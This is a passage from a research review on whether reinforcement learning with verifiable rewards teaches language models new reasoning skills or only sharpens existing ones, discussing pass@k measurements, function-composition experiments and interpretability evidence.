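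Formatting causes the opposite error when a base model solves a problem but states the answer in a form that the grader rejects. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, which raised the base model's scores on all their benchmarks. With this rule and a low sampling temperature, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.5% on MATH500 and reached 77.5% after GRPO, a gain of 13 points. Karan and Du measured a gain of 29 points for the same base model on the same test. The trained models scored almost the same in both studies, so most of the difference between the two gains comes from how the researchers sampled and graded the base model.

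### Longer training

A model might need more time to discover new solutions than these runs allowed. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports that the ProRL team, which used long RL runs on mixed tasks, argues that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve problems its base model couldn't solve under extensive sampling. However, ProRL started from a distilled model, so some of the reasoning it built on came from a teacher.

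Longer training alone doesn't seem to help. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 MATH training problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Repeating one set of problems may narrow a model in a way that training on a varied mixture would not. ProRL differs from these runs in both length and variety.

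Chen and colleagues explain the loss with the pass@k formula. Raising a problem's success rate from zero to 0.1% lifts its pass@256 from zero to about 23%. A problem that the model solves in one of eight training attempts probably has a pass@256 close to 100% already, so more training on it can hardly expand what the model can solve. Such training still concentrates the model's output on the solutions it already produces most often, which can eliminate rare solutions to other problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise traces the losses to borderline problems, on which RL can converge on a wrong approach before the model samples a rare correct one.

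### Problems that the base model never solved

Average performance can fall even as a model learns to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts through ordinary RL. The model began to solve some of them early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that it could solve before, so the total fell.

Part of this movement could be noise. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so a second round of sampling could make the problem look newly solvable without any training. In a test that doesn't depend on this list, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems that it had just failed in all eight training attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Standard GRPO learns nothing from eight failed attempts, but their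 version gave each one a reward of −1, which made those attempts less likely and left more probability for others.

They turned this into a training method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. On MATH500, it raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 75.6% and pass@256 from 96.2% to 96.6%, while GRPO lowered pass@256 to 93.0%. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, only three more problems. On two other benchmarks, pass@256 stayed within 0.2 points of the base model's. The method mostly prevents losses in pass@256, and there is little evidence that it helps the model solve problems the base model can't.

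*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that every gain at pass@1 comes with a loss at larger k. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this loss can be too small to see in a benchmark average at k = 256.

### Combining old skills into new ones

Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to tell which skills a base model had, so Yuan and colleagues built a task where they could control those skills. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes adjacent duplicate letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". Another sorts the letters, so "tihes" becomes "ehist". A two-function problem applies both in turn.

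The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each function separately, by supervised training on its own correct answers. The model then had to recall what each function did from its name alone. Next, they ran RL on two-function problems, rewarding the correct final string, and tested the model on combinations of functions that they had left out of the RL stage.

RL on problems with at most two functions raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. RL on single functions left accuracy on three or more functions near zero. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on the model's own correct attempts, never exceeded 2.6% accuracy on three-function problems, even with two-function training data.

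The pass@k results also differ from those on ordinary benchmarks. On problems with one or two functions, the base model caught up as k grew, but on five-function problems, the RL-trained model's lead widened from 4 points at pass@1 to about 25 at pass@1024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies found no new ability because they tested problems that base models could already solve, which left little need for RL to add any.

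The model's skill at combining steps also transferred to another task. A model that had learned the basic arithmetic steps scored about 17% on Countdown puzzles with three numbers, and RL on string functions raised this to 35%. A model that had not learned those steps gained nothing from the same RL.

It is less certain that combining functions was new to Llama. Before RL, more than half of the model's failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination, often by handling only one of the functions. The first training stage contained only single functions and may have taught the model to stop after one. If so, RL partly restored a habit that Llama had learned in pretraining. Asking the original Llama to apply nested functions, with their definitions in the prompt, would test whether it could already combine them.

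Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the problem by training a small transformer from scratch, so they knew everything in its training data. The model learned rules for rewriting strings, such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", and then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model could succeed only by finding shortcuts, such as rewriting "bae" directly as "a".

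The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check each step. RL first strengthened the model's use of individual rules, and later the model began to merge them into valid shortcuts, which it reused. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also produced shortcuts, but many were invalid because it copies everything in a successful attempt, including the mistakes. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are common in them.

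They found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, which they first taught by supervised training to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time. Before RL, the model rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27 out of 40 in the easiest group of these circuits within 16 attempts, and 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 in the three progressively harder groups. It also learned to simplify "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X, a shortcut that its training had not included or required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine cases.

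This is the strongest evidence that RL can add an ability the starting model lacked, but the starting model failed partly because of the token limit. It knew the rules and might have solved many of these problems one step at a time with a higher limit, so the new ability is a shorter procedure for a task it partly understood.

### When RL fails to combine skills

Other experiments found that training separate skills with RL doesn't by itself teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained this way on mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed two together. Yuan and colleagues reply that the training didn't reward combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills,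 but training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' result. It applied RL to chains of three to five algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Although the model could do each part, RL helped only if the earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues began with two-step problems, which a model sometimes gets right by chance, while a model that never completes a three-part chain gets no reward to learn from.

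Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer a simpler account of how RL can make long problems solvable, which is that it improves accuracy on each step. A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Raising the accuracy of each step to 70% raises this to 17% (0.7⁵). The researchers trained models by RL only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, and found that accuracy on longer problems closely followed the product of the single-step accuracies.

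They call the result a new capability because they treat a success rate below about 2.3% as inability. But a model with a 0.24% success rate would solve the problem about 92% of the time if given 1,024 attempts. If ability means being likely to succeed within a stated number of attempts, the same change is a new capability at 128 attempts and elicitation at 1,024. The change still matters, because without it a user might have to search through 1,024 answers to find a correct one.

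These experiments suggest that RL can teach new combinations of familiar steps when the training problems require them and the model occasionally succeeds. Competition mathematics probably contains both kinds of problem. The theoretical paper *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* attributes RL's gains on unfamiliar problems to this kind of recombination.

### What internal comparisons can separate

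Comparing models' internals is most useful for finding out whether a base model lacked a skill. Steered hybrids closed about three quarters of the gap between base and RL-trained models, and training a few numbers produced much of RL's gain in some models. RL therefore probably taught those models little new mathematics. The sparsity of weight updates is weak evidence on this question because it depends mostly on rounding and the learning rate.

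The same experiments can't easily distinguish a base model that combined reasoning steps correctly but unreliably from one that never did so. If the base model could do every step but never put them in the right order, a steered hybrid would supply that order and still close the gap. Experiments with small trained vectors leave the same question open.

For the same reason, finding a feature in the base model doesn't show that the base model had the ability. After the first stage of Yuan and colleagues' experiment, Llama could apply each function, so it must have had some internal representation of each one, but it solved only about 5% of three-function problems. A crosscoder comparing the model before and after RL would probably class those representations as shared, and a researcher might conclude that RL had added nothing. A similar case comes from distillation, where the backtracking direction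 existed in the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, but didn't make it backtrack.

Conversely, features that seem new can make existing ability look like new ability. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that RL mostly amplified reasoning features that the base model already had, but it also found 13 that were inactive in the first RL checkpoints and clearly active by the end. The paper concludes that RL built these from scratch. But if a base model reflects on its work in one answer out of 500, a feature for reflection would rarely be active in that model's own text and would appear to emerge as RL made reflection common. Running the early and late models on the same text would test this explanation.

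Combining the two kinds of evidence would help more than refining either one. Researchers could sort problems by how often the base model solves them in 1,024 attempts, then build steered hybrids for each group. If a hybrid solved problems that the base model never solved, researchers could replace the reasoning model's choice of steps with a fixed or random order. If the hybrid still succeeded, that would suggest the base model needed only general steering. If it failed, that would suggest RL had taught the order of the steps.

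### The models behind the evidence

Almost all these studies use open models of modest size. Yue and colleagues used models with up to 32 billion weights, Yuan and colleagues used one with 8 billion, and Chen and colleagues and Karan and Du used models with 7 billion or fewer. Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not hold for larger models or more varied training data, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether RL on a larger scale could eventually surpass the base model.

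Larger base models probably have more ability for RL to draw out. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) measures base-model reasoning with pass@k because base models often make formatting errors and their results vary between attempts. It reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-Base can solve difficult problems without worked examples, though they seldom succeed on any one attempt. Newer base models may also have seen more reasoning text during pretraining, so some of the ability RL draws out may have come from other reasoning models.

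The strongest models are closed, so outsiders can't sample from their base versions or read their activations. Their RL training is probably much longer and more varied than the runs in these studies, which would give them more opportunities to combine skills. Results from small open models may therefore understate how much new ability RL adds to the strongest models.
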